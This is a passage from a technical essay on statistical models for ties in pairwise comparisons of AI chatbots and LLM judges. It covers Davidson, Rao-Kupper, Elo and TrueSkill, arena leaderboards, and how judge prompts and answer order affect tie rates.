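In our example, A's odds of winning are 360/640 and B's are 300/700. A's odds divided by B's equal the square of the strength ratio, so the strength ratio is √1.3125 = 1.146 and A leads by 24 points. The product of the two odds is 1/c², so c is 2.04, which corresponds to a threshold of 124 points. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes a general form of this approach, in which the perceived difference can follow other distributions. If the data contain no ties, the estimated threshold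 is zero.

The threshold plausibly describes how people judge. Seymour and Hernandez (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*, asked people with local knowledge which of two electoral wards had more honour-based abuse, and let them answer that the two were about equal. Participants gave that answer in 14% of comparisons in one county and 26% in another. In earlier surveys without a tie option, participants had found it tiring to choose between similar wards.

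Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. With a tie parameter ν of at least 0,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

The formula for B's chance of winning has π_B in the numerator. Dividing A's chance by B's leaves π_A/π_B, whatever the value of ν, so the estimated ratio is again 360/300 and the lead is 32 points. The ties affect only ν, which is 340/√(360 × 300) = 1.03.

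| Rule | A's lead in Elo points | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 32 | 5 to 58 | 2.33 |
| Half a win each | 21 | 3 to 38 | 2.34 |
| Rao-Kupper | 24 | 4 to 43 | 2.33 |
| Davidson | 32 | 5 to 58 | 2.33 |

With correct standard errors, the four rules give almost exactly the same strength of evidence that A is better. McNemar's test, which uses only A's 360 wins and 300 losses, also gives z = 2.34.

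### What each gap measures

The gaps differ because the 32-point lead is based only on votes in which someone prefers one model, while the 21-point lead is based on all votes. A wins 54.5% of the votes with a preference, and its average score over all votes is 53%. The win share and the accuracy difference on a benchmark differ in the same way.

Another way to compare the rules is to ask what would have happened if the voters had not been allowed to call a tie. Each gap is the one that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would give if the 340 ties had split in a particular way:

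| Rule | Split of the 340 ties | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties, or Davidson | 185 to 155 | 545 to 455 |
| Rao-Kupper | 174 to 166 | 534 to 466 |
| Half a win each | 170 to 170 | 530 to 470 |

Dropping ties assumes that voters who called a tie would favour A as strongly as the other voters did if they had to choose, while counting each tie as half a win for each side assumes they would split evenly. Rao and Kupper's model implies that they would favour A slightly, because a voter who sees a difference too small to mention is still a little more likely to see one in A's favour. We can't determine which assumption is right from the votes alone, but an arena could find out by asking some of the voters who call a tie to choose anyway.

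The rules diverge further as ties become more common. With 3,400 ties instead of 340, A's lead would still be 32 points under Davidson's model or with ties dropped, but it would fall to 17 under Rao and Kupper's model and to 5 with ties counted as half wins. For closely matched models, the lead with half wins is roughly the lead with ties dropped multiplied by the share of votes that are decisive. In the original example, that is 32 × 0.66, or 21 points.

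### The error bar on half wins

When ties count as half wins, the error bar is often too wide because it is calculated as if every vote were a win or a loss. A has 530 points from 1,000 votes, and the formula for 530 successes in 1,000 trials gives a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. A's score is 3 percentage points above 50%, so z is 1.90 and the p-value is 0.057, just short of significance at the 5% level.

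That formula assumes that every vote scores 0 or 1. A tie scores 0.5, which is much closer to the average, so the scores vary less than the formula implies. The average squared score is 0.36 + 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.445. Subtracting 0.53² gives a variance of 0.164 instead of 0.249, so the standard error is 1.28 points, z is 2.34 and the p-value is 0.019. In Elo points, the interval for A's lead is 3 to 38, while the incorrect formula gives −1 to 42.

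For closely matched models, the incorrect standard error is too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − t), where t is the share of ties. The excess is 12% with 20% ties and 23% with 34% ties. Ordinary logistic regression gives this incorrect standard error if we enter each tie as two half-weight rows, one a win and the other a loss. Resampling the votes avoids the problem because it uses the actual variation in the scores.

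Effective sample size could mean two things here. For the average score, it is about 1,520, the number of votes without ties that would give the same standard error. For deciding which model is better, it is the 660 decisive votes. As on a benchmark, ties make the average score more precise without adding evidence that A is better.

### One pair and a network of models

Davidson's model ignores ties when it compares two models in isolation, but not when it rates many models together. Suppose model C also faces B in 1,000 votes, with 485 wins, 415 losses and 100 ties. C's average score against B is higher than A's (53.5% vs. 53.0%), but its share of the decisive votes is smaller (53.9% vs. 54.5%).

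| Rule | A's lead over B | C's lead over B | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 32 | 27 | A |
| Davidson, each pair separately | 32 | 27 | A |
| Davidson, one ν for both pairs | 27 | 31 | C |
| Rao-Kupper, one c for both pairs | 20 | 28 | C |
| Half a win each | 21 | 24 | C |

When Davidson's model has a separate ν for each pair, a larger ν can fully explain why A and B tie so often. If A and B share one ν with C and B, the fitted value is about 0.57, which is too low for the first pair and too high for the second. The model can then account for A's extra ties only by moving A's estimated strength closer to B's.

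Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, writes out the likelihood, which shows how this happens. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

T log ν + Σ s_i log π_i − Σ n_ij log(π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

Here T is the total number of ties, s_i is model i's total score with ties counted as half, and n_ij is the number of contests between models i and j. The formula does not include individual wins and losses, because the total scores contain all the information about them that the model uses. If every pair of models has met equally often, Davidson's model and the Bradley-Terry model with half wins both rank them by total score, so the two rankings are identical. As Edwards notes, Rao and Kupper's model does not always follow that order.

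Edwards argues that ties between two players should cancel out part of the leader's advantage, and that Davidson's model does not go far enough in this direction. If a tie counts as half a win, a match with 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 ties has the same score as one that ends 48 to 24 without ties. Fitted to each match alone, however, Davidson's model makes the winner four times as strong as the loser in the match with ties and only twice as strong in the one without. On the Elo scale, these leads are 241 and 120 points. Edwards considers this undesirable because frequent ties suggest that two players are close in strength. He proposes estimating the strengths first, from scores that count ties as half, and only then estimating how often ties occur.

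The argument is more convincing for chess than for chatbots. Chess players who keep drawing have repeatedly failed to beat each other, but two chatbots may tie because people asked them easy questions, such as the capital of France, and those ties are little evidence of how they would compare on a difficult question. If some pairs receive more easy prompts, or come from the same developer and write in a similar style, a rating system that uses the same tie parameter for every pair will count the resulting ties as evidence of equal strength.

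### Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill

The original Elo system updates ratings after every contest instead of fitting all the results at once. The new rating is

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score from the Bradley-Terry formula, and K controls the size of the rating changes. If K is 16 and A leads by 100 points, A's expected score is 0.64, so a tie lowers A's rating by about 2 points and a loss lowers it by about 10.

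Elo's rule therefore uses ties without giving any probability that they will occur. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which probabilities would justify it. Imagine that every contest consists of two hidden rounds, and that A wins each round independently with probability E. A wins the contest by winning both rounds, and the contest is a tie if each side wins one:

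P(A wins) = E²

P(tie) = 2E(1 − E)

P(B wins) = (1 − E)²

A's expected score is E² + E(1 − E), which equals E, as the Elo formula requires. The update follows from how quickly the logarithm of each outcome's probability changes as A's rating rises. Apart from a constant factor set by the rating scale, this rate is 2(1 − E) after a win, 1 − 2E after a tie and −2E after a loss. All three equal 2(S − E), and K can absorb the factor of 2. Elo's update is therefore one step towards the ratings that best fit the results under this model.

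The hidden rounds are also a case of Davidson's model. If E is √π_A/(√π_A + √π_B), then A's chance of winning both rounds, E², is π_A/(π_A + π_B + 2√(π_A π_B)), which is Davidson's formula with ν = 2. Two equal players each win both rounds 25% of the time, so half of their contests should be ties. In Davidson's model, the tie rate between equal players is ν/(2 + ν), so a rate of 34% corresponds to a ν of only 1.03.

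Assuming 50% ties does little harm to the ratings, because the half-point rule requires only that the expected score be right, but it does matter for predictions and error bars. A model that is 21 points ahead has an expected score of 53%, which readers often mistake for its chance of winning, 36% in our example. The correct z for A's lead is 2.34. Using the standard error from the hidden-rounds model would give 2.69, and the ordinary binomial formula, which assumes no ties, gives 1.90.

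Szczecinski and Djebbi proposed a version of Elo with an adjustable tie parameter, ν, and tested it on ten seasons of English Premier League football, in which about a quarter of matches were draws. Predictions that assumed the 50% draw rate were poor. Keeping the ordinary Elo ratings and changing only the formula that converts them into probabilities gave an average error score of 0.98, where lower is better. This was almost as good as the new system, which scored 0.97 with a ν of 0.7. Bookmakers' odds scored 0.95.

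Glicko, which Mark Glickman published in 1999, also records how uncertain each rating is. Edwards explains that Glicko treats a draw as half a win plus half a loss, so a draw reduces a rating's uncertainty by as much as a win against the same opponent. This is the ordinary binomial calculation again, so Glicko tends to overstate the uncertainty when draws are common. Szczecinski and Djebbi point out that Glicko's outcome probabilities do not add up to 1. For two equal players, the formulas give 50% each for a win, a loss and a draw.

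TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, uses a threshold as the Rao-Kupper model does, but assumes that players' performances are normally distributed. A contest is a draw if the two performances differ by less than a margin, which the operator sets to match how often draws occur in the game. A draw brings the two ratings closer together unless they were already equal.

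### Do ties depend on the gap or on the level?

These models all assume that ties become rarer as one competitor pulls ahead. The table sets the Davidson and Rao-Kupper parameters to the values from our example and compares the models at the same expected score for the stronger side:

| Expected score | Davidson | Rao-Kupper | Elo's implied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% ties | 34% ties | 50% ties |
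| 76% | 27% ties | 24% ties | 37% ties |
| 91% | 14% ties | 10% ties | 17% ties |

Arena votes do not fit this pattern well. Tang and colleagues found that the chance of a draw hardly changed with the gap between the two models' ratings, and that ratings predicted outcomes better when they were calculated without draws.

Ties may also depend on how strong the two competitors are overall. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games between chess masters and found that draws were more common between stronger players, even when the rating gap was the same. He suggests this is because strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. His model adds two terms to Davidson's, which let the tie rate and the advantage of playing white rise or fall with the pair's average strength.

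Glickman fitted a model whose tie parameter depends on the players' strength to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. It fitted much better than a version with a constant tie parameter, but the effect of strength was modest. Setting aside the advantage of playing white, the model predicts that two equal players of average strength draw 23.8% of their games. For two strong players, rated about 350 Elo points higher, the formula gives 28.4%. Glickman mistakenly reports 48.9% because his calculation leaves the players' strengths out of the terms for a win and a loss. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) applies the same idea to correspondence chess.

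In chess, draws become more common as players get stronger, but chatbots may tie often at both ends of a ranking, because judges could call a tie when both answers are good or when both are bad. A rating system could not describe that pattern with a single term for average strength.

### Chatbot Arena with better tie models

Ameli and colleagues tested models of ties on Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 chatbots and 3,455 different pairs. They fitted 30 variants of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. With a single tie parameter, both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors above 10% on ties. The Rao-Kupper model fitted slightly better than the Davidson model.

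The obvious remedy is a separate tie parameter for every pair, but that would need 3,455 of them, and many pairs have few votes. Ameli and colleagues instead build each pair's parameter from numbers that belong to the individual models:

η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

In Rao and Kupper's model, η is the logarithm of c. Each chatbot has two short lists of numbers, g, which the software estimates from the votes, and φ, which is fixed in advance. Each list has one entry per factor. To get a chatbot's contribution to the pair's threshold, the software multiplies its two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With 10 factors, the model uses 1,290 numbers to describe ties, compared with one in the original version.

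The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, weighted toward pairs with more votes. The held-out data are a random 10% excluded from fitting.

| Rao-Kupper version | Parameters | Error on all data, after fitting to all data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 130 | 104 | 67 |
| 10 factors | 1,419 | 23 | 32 |
| 20 factors | 2,709 | 17 | 66 |

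Using 10 factors halves the original model's error on new data. With 20, the model fits the known votes more closely but predicts new ones no better than the original, because it has started to fit noise. The paper's claim that the method reduces errors by two orders of magnitude appears to refer to each chatbot's overall tie rate in the data used for fitting, and is not a good guide to how well the method predicts new votes. The paper also displays its main ranking using 20 factors, although 10 did better in its own test.

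The choice of model had little effect on the ranking. The top chatbots kept stable positions under every variant charted, while lower-ranked ones moved more. The rank correlation between any two of the 30 variants' rankings was at least 0.96, which means they disagreed on the order of at most about 2% of pairs of chatbots. Most of the differences came from whether a variant allowed the chatbots' performances to be correlated, not from how it handled ties. A complicated tie model therefore adds little if an arena's operators only want a ranking, but they need more than one tie parameter to predict how often users will see no difference.

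Ties also affect the estimated strengths less when the tie model is more flexible. If every pair had its own ν in Davidson's model, the estimated strengths would be the same as if we had dropped the ties. In the example with models A, B and C, A would again rank ahead of C.

### A test that Davidson's model failed

Davidson's model did much worse when Wainer ranked 16 machine-learning algorithms on up to 132 data sets. Each data set counted as one contest, and two algorithms tied if the difference in their accuracy was small compared with its variation across repeated tests. Wainer also tried dropping ties, counting a tie as half a win for each algorithm, and counting it as a full win for each. Counting full wins would turn our example into 700 wins to 640, a rating lead of 16 points.

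The three simple rules performed about equally well. On the full data, the 90% ranges they predicted for the number of wins contained the actual number 85% to 95% of the time. The ranges from Davidson's model did so less than half the time. Wainer found this surprising, since Davidson's model was the only method designed for ties, and chose to count ties as half wins for the rest of the paper.

This is weaker evidence against Davidson's model than it seems, because the simple rules only divide a fixed number of wins between two algorithms, while Davidson's model also has to predict how many contests will be ties. Wainer's main measure of fit has a similar problem, because it compares models of two outcomes with a model of three. Ameli and colleagues warn against comparing likelihoods in this way.

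The model itself may also contain an error. Wainer's paper describes Davidson's formula for winning as the probability of a win given no tie. The formula actually gives the overall probability of a win, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability given no tie. If the software followed the paper's description, its predicted win rates would have been too low for both sides, which could produce failures like these. The result still fits the evidence from Chatbot Arena that one tie parameter is not enough to describe ties across many pairs, but it does not show that Davidson's model ranks competitors badly.

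### Ties that look like contradictions

Some methods remove votes before they calculate ratings, and ties can affect which votes they remove. Huang and colleagues have a language model judge every pair of answers to a prompt. They reword each prompt in several ways and discard the versions on which the verdicts form too many cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also count it as a contradiction if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

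Rao and Kupper's model predicts this pattern. Suppose a judge notices only differences above 124 points, and A's answer is 80 points better than B's, which is 80 points better than C's. The judge will tie A with B and B with C, but correctly prefer A's answer to C's, which is 160 points worse. Huang and colleagues count each tie as a preference in both directions, so these three verdicts form a cycle and count against the prompt. A strict filter could therefore discard prompts on which the judge was consistent but could not see small differences.

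### Choosing a rule

We should drop ties if we want to know which model people prefer when they have a preference. To estimate how much users would gain by switching models, it is better to count each tie as half a win, because users who see no difference gain nothing. The standard error must then account for ties. Davidson's or Rao and Kupper's model is worth the extra work mainly when we want to predict the ties themselves.

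An arena should state its rule for counting ties and publish the wins, losses and ties for each pair, so that others can recalculate the rating gaps. Without the tie rates, we can't safely compare gaps from different arenas, or from the same arena at different times. For example, suppose "both are bad" votes replaced 7.8 percentage points of decisive votes, the size of the shift Chen and colleagues found, and the arena counted them as half wins. A's lead would shrink from 21 points to 18, even though neither model had changed and A still won 54.5% of the decisive votes.

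## What does a judge mean by "tie"?

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that the judge missed the difference, was told to ignore it, or changed its verdict when we swapped the order of the answers. Rating systems usually count all of these the same way. The tie rate depends heavily on how we ask the question, so it reflects the judging procedure as well as the models.

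### Arena ratings without draws

Most rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption by skipping the rating updates for draws. They went through the battles from three arenas in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They still included draws among the results to predict, and the systems predicted a draw whenever two models' ratings were close enough.

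Average accuracy rose under all four rating systems, by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online Bradley-Terry system, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains did not come from using fewer battles. The gains were small, though. In the search arena, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, and always predicting a draw would have been right roughly 30–40% of the time.

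The draws therefore made the ratings slightly worse, but they may still hold some information about strength. TrueSkill gained least, and it is the only one of the four systems with its own model of draws, so part of the harm may come from how the other systems use them. Tang and colleagues instead suggest that Elo gained most because it does not track how uncertain a rating is.

In their view, draws depend mostly on the prompt. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, 35% more likely on the most objective ones, and less likely on the most subjective. The easiest and most objective prompts may be largely the same, since easy questions often have a single correct answer. But the prompt doesn't explain most draws. If other prompts end in a draw 35% of the time, a 37% increase brings the easiest ones to 48%, and voters still pick a winner in more than half of those battles.

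### Do close models tie more often?

Tang and colleagues found almost no link between ties and the gap in ratings, but in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* Wilson Lee found a strong one. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its margin (the distance between a model's share of the decisive votes and 50%) was −0.575.

| | Tang and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One battle | One pair of models |
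| Sample | 106,000 battles | 34 pairs in the main analysis |
| Filter | None | At least 200 decisive votes per pair |
| Measure of closeness | Gap between the models' ratings | Margin in the pair's own votes |
| Tie rate | Roughly 30–40% | Median of 11.4% |
| Result | Draws 4% to 11% less likely in the widest tenth of gaps, otherwise flat | Median of 21.1% for margins up to 0.1 |

Both findings can be true, because Lee's pairs include very unequal ones. At the median margin, the stronger model took 82% of the decisive votes, a lead of about 265 Elo points. Tie rates should hardly change over much smaller gaps. Davidson's model, set to 34% ties between equal models, predicts 33% at a gap of 100 points and 31% at 200. That drop is about as large as the one Tang and colleagues saw in their widest tenth of gaps. If most of their battles were between models less than 200 points apart, we would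 expect a nearly flat curve. This explanation is a conjecture, because Tang and colleagues sorted the gaps by percentile, not by points.

Tang and colleagues probably also counted "both are bad" votes, which Lee seems to have left out. These votes depend on how good the answers are, not on the gap between them, so including them would weaken any link between draws and closeness. The unit of analysis matters less than it seems. Averaging over a pair's votes raises a correlation by removing noise, but Tang and colleagues compared draw rates, which noise in single votes does not shrink.

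Lee's correlation is also imprecise. If it was computed from the 34 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to −0.29. Only six of those pairs had margins of 0.1 or less. Tie rates also fall more steeply as margins grow than closeness alone would produce under Davidson's model. If close pairs tie 21% of the time, the model predicts 17% ties at the median margin.

Similar answers may explain some of the rest. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similar wording tie more often, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43. Two sizes of one model tied more often than unrelated models at every level of closeness in strength they examined, and two versions of one model did so at three of the four levels. Related models are often close in strength, so someone comparing tie rates with margins can mistake the effect of similar answers for an effect of closeness.

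When voters pick a winner between related models, their choices are more one-sided than the ratings predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Frequent ties between related models are therefore poor evidence that the models are equally good.

### Voters who reject both answers

Voters' standard for "both are bad" can change over time. Across 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter (identified by network address), so new voters cannot account for all of the increase. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote.

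The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so judgments of which answer was better did not drift in the same way. An arena that counts "both are bad" as an ordinary tie therefore combines a stable comparison between models with a standard for bad answers that changes over time.

If it records the two separately, it can correct for the drift. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from pairs of other models and subtracted it from a given model's votes. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

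### Ties created by a prompt

LLM judges tend to favour answers that look well sourced, so developers often add an instruction to ignore citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what such instructions remove besides this bias. Each pair in their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, has one answer that displays source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence and one plain answer. The judge can choose either answer or a tie.

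On 200 pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. They almost never chose the plain one. Length did not cause this bias, since the judges nearly always rejected an answer with added padding. Under the strictest prompt, all three judges called a tie every time, which is the right verdict when the content is the same.

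The researchers then built 100 pairs with a real difference in quality. Both answers in a pair reach the same correct conclusion, but the cited one omits or weakens a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators, who did not know which answer should win, both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs and called the other nine ties. Each LLM judge saw every pair in both orders, and the table shows how often it chose the plain answer. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

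| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Do not prefer an answer merely for looking sourced | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97% |
| Judge correctness first, then support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 90% | 43% |
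| Call a tie if the final answers match | 2% | 11% | 15% | 25.5% | 52% |
| Two-step method | 99% | 100% | 97% | 98.5% | 96.5% |

The fifth prompt required a tie even if one answer had better support, so the judges were mostly following instructions when their results collapsed. The third and fourth prompts are better evidence because they resemble common instructions and still let the judge reward better support. With the fourth, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons with a real difference would have an effective sample size of about 715, if that means the number of decisive verdicts.

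Claude's ties also rarely matched the annotators'. Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 pairs, and the annotators had called a tie on only five of those. For DeepSeek, it was five of 33. Randomly chosen pairs would have matched almost as well, since the annotators called ties on 9% of the whole set. The totals imply that Claude called a tie in both orders on just 15 of its 42 pairs, so most of its ties depended on which answer came first.

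A mild warning may be enough to control the bias. In another 100 pairs, the cited answer was only slightly less specific than the plain one. With no warning, GPT-5.5 chose the weaker, cited answer 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. The second prompt in the table reduced all three rates to zero and produced ties in at most 3% of the comparisons with a real difference in quality. It is unclear whether this prompt would also work on answers with the same content, because the researchers did not try the intermediate prompts on those pairs.

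### Three kinds of tie

Zhao and colleagues use these sets of pairs to separate three kinds of tie:

- A **correct tie** is one between answers with the same content.
- A **calibrated tie** is one on a pair that people cannot separate reliably either. At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of the pairs with a slight difference, and under the third and fourth prompts the three commercial judges did so in 93% to 99.5% of comparisons.
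- A **resolution-destroying tie** hides a difference that people can see.

A high tie rate is therefore good on the first set of pairs and bad on the set with a real difference. An overall rate can't show which kind of tie a judge is producing.

Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at or above 93% when one answer was plainly wrong. The detailed results behind that figure come from the two-step method, so they do not show how well the strict prompts handled such pairs.

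### Judging in two steps

In the two-step method, the model first reduces each answer to a form with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning and any missing support. The form leaves out source titles and citation marks. In a second call, the model compares the two forms without seeing the original answers.

This removed most of the bias. When two full answers differed only in their citations, the three commercial judges called a tie in 400, 399 and 372 of 400 comparisons. On the pairs with a real difference, all five judges still chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time.

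The choice of method can also change a ranking. The researchers compared four versions of a question-answering system, counting a tie as half a win. When GPT-5.5 simply chose the better answer, the full version with citations scored 98.2% and the same version without them scored 66.6%. With the two-step method, they scored 83.2% and 83.0%.

However, the test suits the method unusually well. The form has a field for missing support, which is the flaw the researchers planted, so the first call may do much of the judging. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. The method also costs five to six times as much as a single comparison.

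A smaller set of 50 finance questions, where the flaw was instead a missing step in the arithmetic, gave similar results. DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time under the fourth prompt but every time with the two-step method.

### Ties from coarse scores

Direct comparison can resolve many of the ties that coarse scores create. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, first by scoring each answer separately and then by comparing the two directly. The tie rate was 59.8% with separate scores and 3.9% with direct comparison. On the pairs with tied scores and a known better answer, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on average, ranging from 66.3% where the difference between the answers was small to 94.1% where it was large.

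Direct comparison also removed ties that should have stayed. The scores tied on about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs, and on about 520 of those, neither answer was better by the reference measure. Direct comparison produced only about 270 ties in total, and about 77 of them were on pairs with a known better answer, so the judge must have picked a winner on at least 320 of the 520 pairs.

A verdict recovered in this way provides less evidence than one from a perfect judge. Suppose that A gives the better answer in 60% of the pairs that differ, and that the judge is right 78.5% of the time, whichever model's answer is better. A wins only 55.7% of the verdicts. Detecting its lead with 80% power takes about 600 decisive verdicts, compared with 200 for a perfect judge, so each verdict provides about a third as much evidence. At 66.3% accuracy, it provides about a ninth as much.

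The advantage may not extend to choosing among several answers. The judge did worse at finding the best of four answers when it compared every pair than when it scored each answer separately, both with a smaller model and in a pilot with GPT-5.

A scoring rule can create ties without any judge. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared AI agents on tasks with many steps. About 75% of comparisons tied when only success or failure counted, and about 50% when agents received credit for partial progress. Preferring the agent that made the same progress sooner reduced ties to about 35%, but this rule measures speed as well as success, so it could mislead a buyer who does not care about speed.

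### Ties from swapping the order

Some protocols give the judge no tie option. Instead, the judge compares the two answers twice, with their positions swapped, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method with four small open models judging which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had graded the two passages differently in every pair, so a tie was never the correct verdict.

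Each model's two verdicts conflicted on 30% to 45% of the pairs. The paper gives the lowest rate as 24%, but this is probably a misprint, because that model's outcomes add up to 100% only if the rate is about 30%. When a model's two verdicts agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

Yu and colleagues interpret a conflict as the model treating both passages as equally relevant, but the models' confidence suggests otherwise. In about three-quarters of the conflicts, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, whereas a judge that saw no difference should have been unsure. The model chose the same position both times, so position outweighed content. Even when one passage was the best available and the other was irrelevant, swapping their order changed which passage the models chose nearly a third of the time.

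Conflicts become more common as the difference between two texts shrinks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six LLM judges compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the texts swapped positions for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. A conflict is therefore some evidence that two texts are close, though weaker evidence than a tie in both orders.

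No fixed correction for position would have worked. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts conflicted, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the readability task but only 3% of the time on the essays.

A judge with many conflicts can still rank a wide field well. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on the readability task, but its ranking matched the human one almost as closely as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. This helps little when a developer compares two versions of one model, because most of those pairs are close.

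### Verdicts that change on repetition

A judge may also be undecided between two answers even when a single trial gives a decisive verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models each compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. This instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate across pairs was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. It took a majority vote of 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, though that verdict may itself be wrong.

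Yagubyan describes these comparisons as forced choices, but the prompts allowed a tie. A tie was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict for three pairs and GPT-4o-mini's for none. The two judges evidently have different thresholds for choosing a winner. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in five of 20 tests.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of deviating verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining deviations to small variations in how the provider's computers run the model. The order of the answers also varied randomly between trials, at least in the main experiment, so position may explain some of the instability.

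The same judges' separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison exaggerates differences that hardly exist. Landesberg's results suggest that the scores may instead be too coarse, because GPT-5 often found a real difference between answers with identical scores. The answers in Yagubyan's study averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to separate them. Without an independent measure of which answer was better, we can't tell whether the scores missed real differences or the comparisons exaggerated small ones.

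### What to record

Every protocol that compares two answers should offer a tie option. If judges who call a tie must then choose anyway, the protocol should store that choice separately, because a reluctant choice is likely to be wrong more often. Human voters also need separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad". Every vote should be dated, and the arena should keep some unchanged models in circulation to correct for voters' rising standards.

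An LLM judge should see each pair in both orders, and the record should keep both verdicts. They can be interpreted roughly as follows, with A and B standing for the answers and not their positions:

| Original order | Swapped order | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The judge prefers A |
| A | Tie | The judge may slightly prefer A |
| Tie | Tie | The judge sees no difference that counts under the prompt |
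| A | B | Position or chance outweighed any difference |

Strength of preference is also worth recording, and people could do this by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better". An LLM judge's internal confidence is a poor guide, since in Yu and colleagues' tests it averaged 95% to 98% even when the verdict was wrong. Landesberg instead asked the judge to state the probability that one answer was better. The stated probabilities missed the actual success rates by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for the internal ones. Repeating the comparison can also show strength, since 48 wins in 50 trials indicate a firmer preference than 28.

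To find out what a judge's ties mean, we can mix in pairs with known answers. Some should have the same content, which the judge should call a tie. Others should have a difference that people have confirmed, and there the judge should choose correctly. If it calls no ties on 100 pairs with a confirmed difference, we can be 95% confident that it would call ties on fewer than 3% of similar pairs. We need to repeat the test whenever the judge's prompt changes.

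## How many votes separate neighbours on an arena leaderboard?

Most neighbours at the top of the best-known arena leaderboard are too close for any realistic number of votes to separate. The platform, Arena (formerly LMArena, and before that Chatbot Arena), listed 427 models and 9.24 million votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Neighbours in the top 50 are about one point apart on average. Detecting a one-point lead with 90% power would take nearly a million direct votes between the two models, while a 20-point lead would take about 2,400.

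### How Arena ranks models

Arena's *FAQ* explains that Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes people cast before they see the models' names. It uses an open-source package called Arena-Rank. LMArena announced that it reweights the data to treat models with fewer battles fairly, and that an extension can adjust for the style of the answers. Reweighted votes hold less information than the same number of equally weighted votes.

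LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package calculates confidence intervals with a formula, whereas the older code refitted the ratings to many resampled sets of votes. In the example on the package's page, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124.1 with a variance of 10.85, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √10.85, or 6.5 points, on either side.

### How ties enter the ratings

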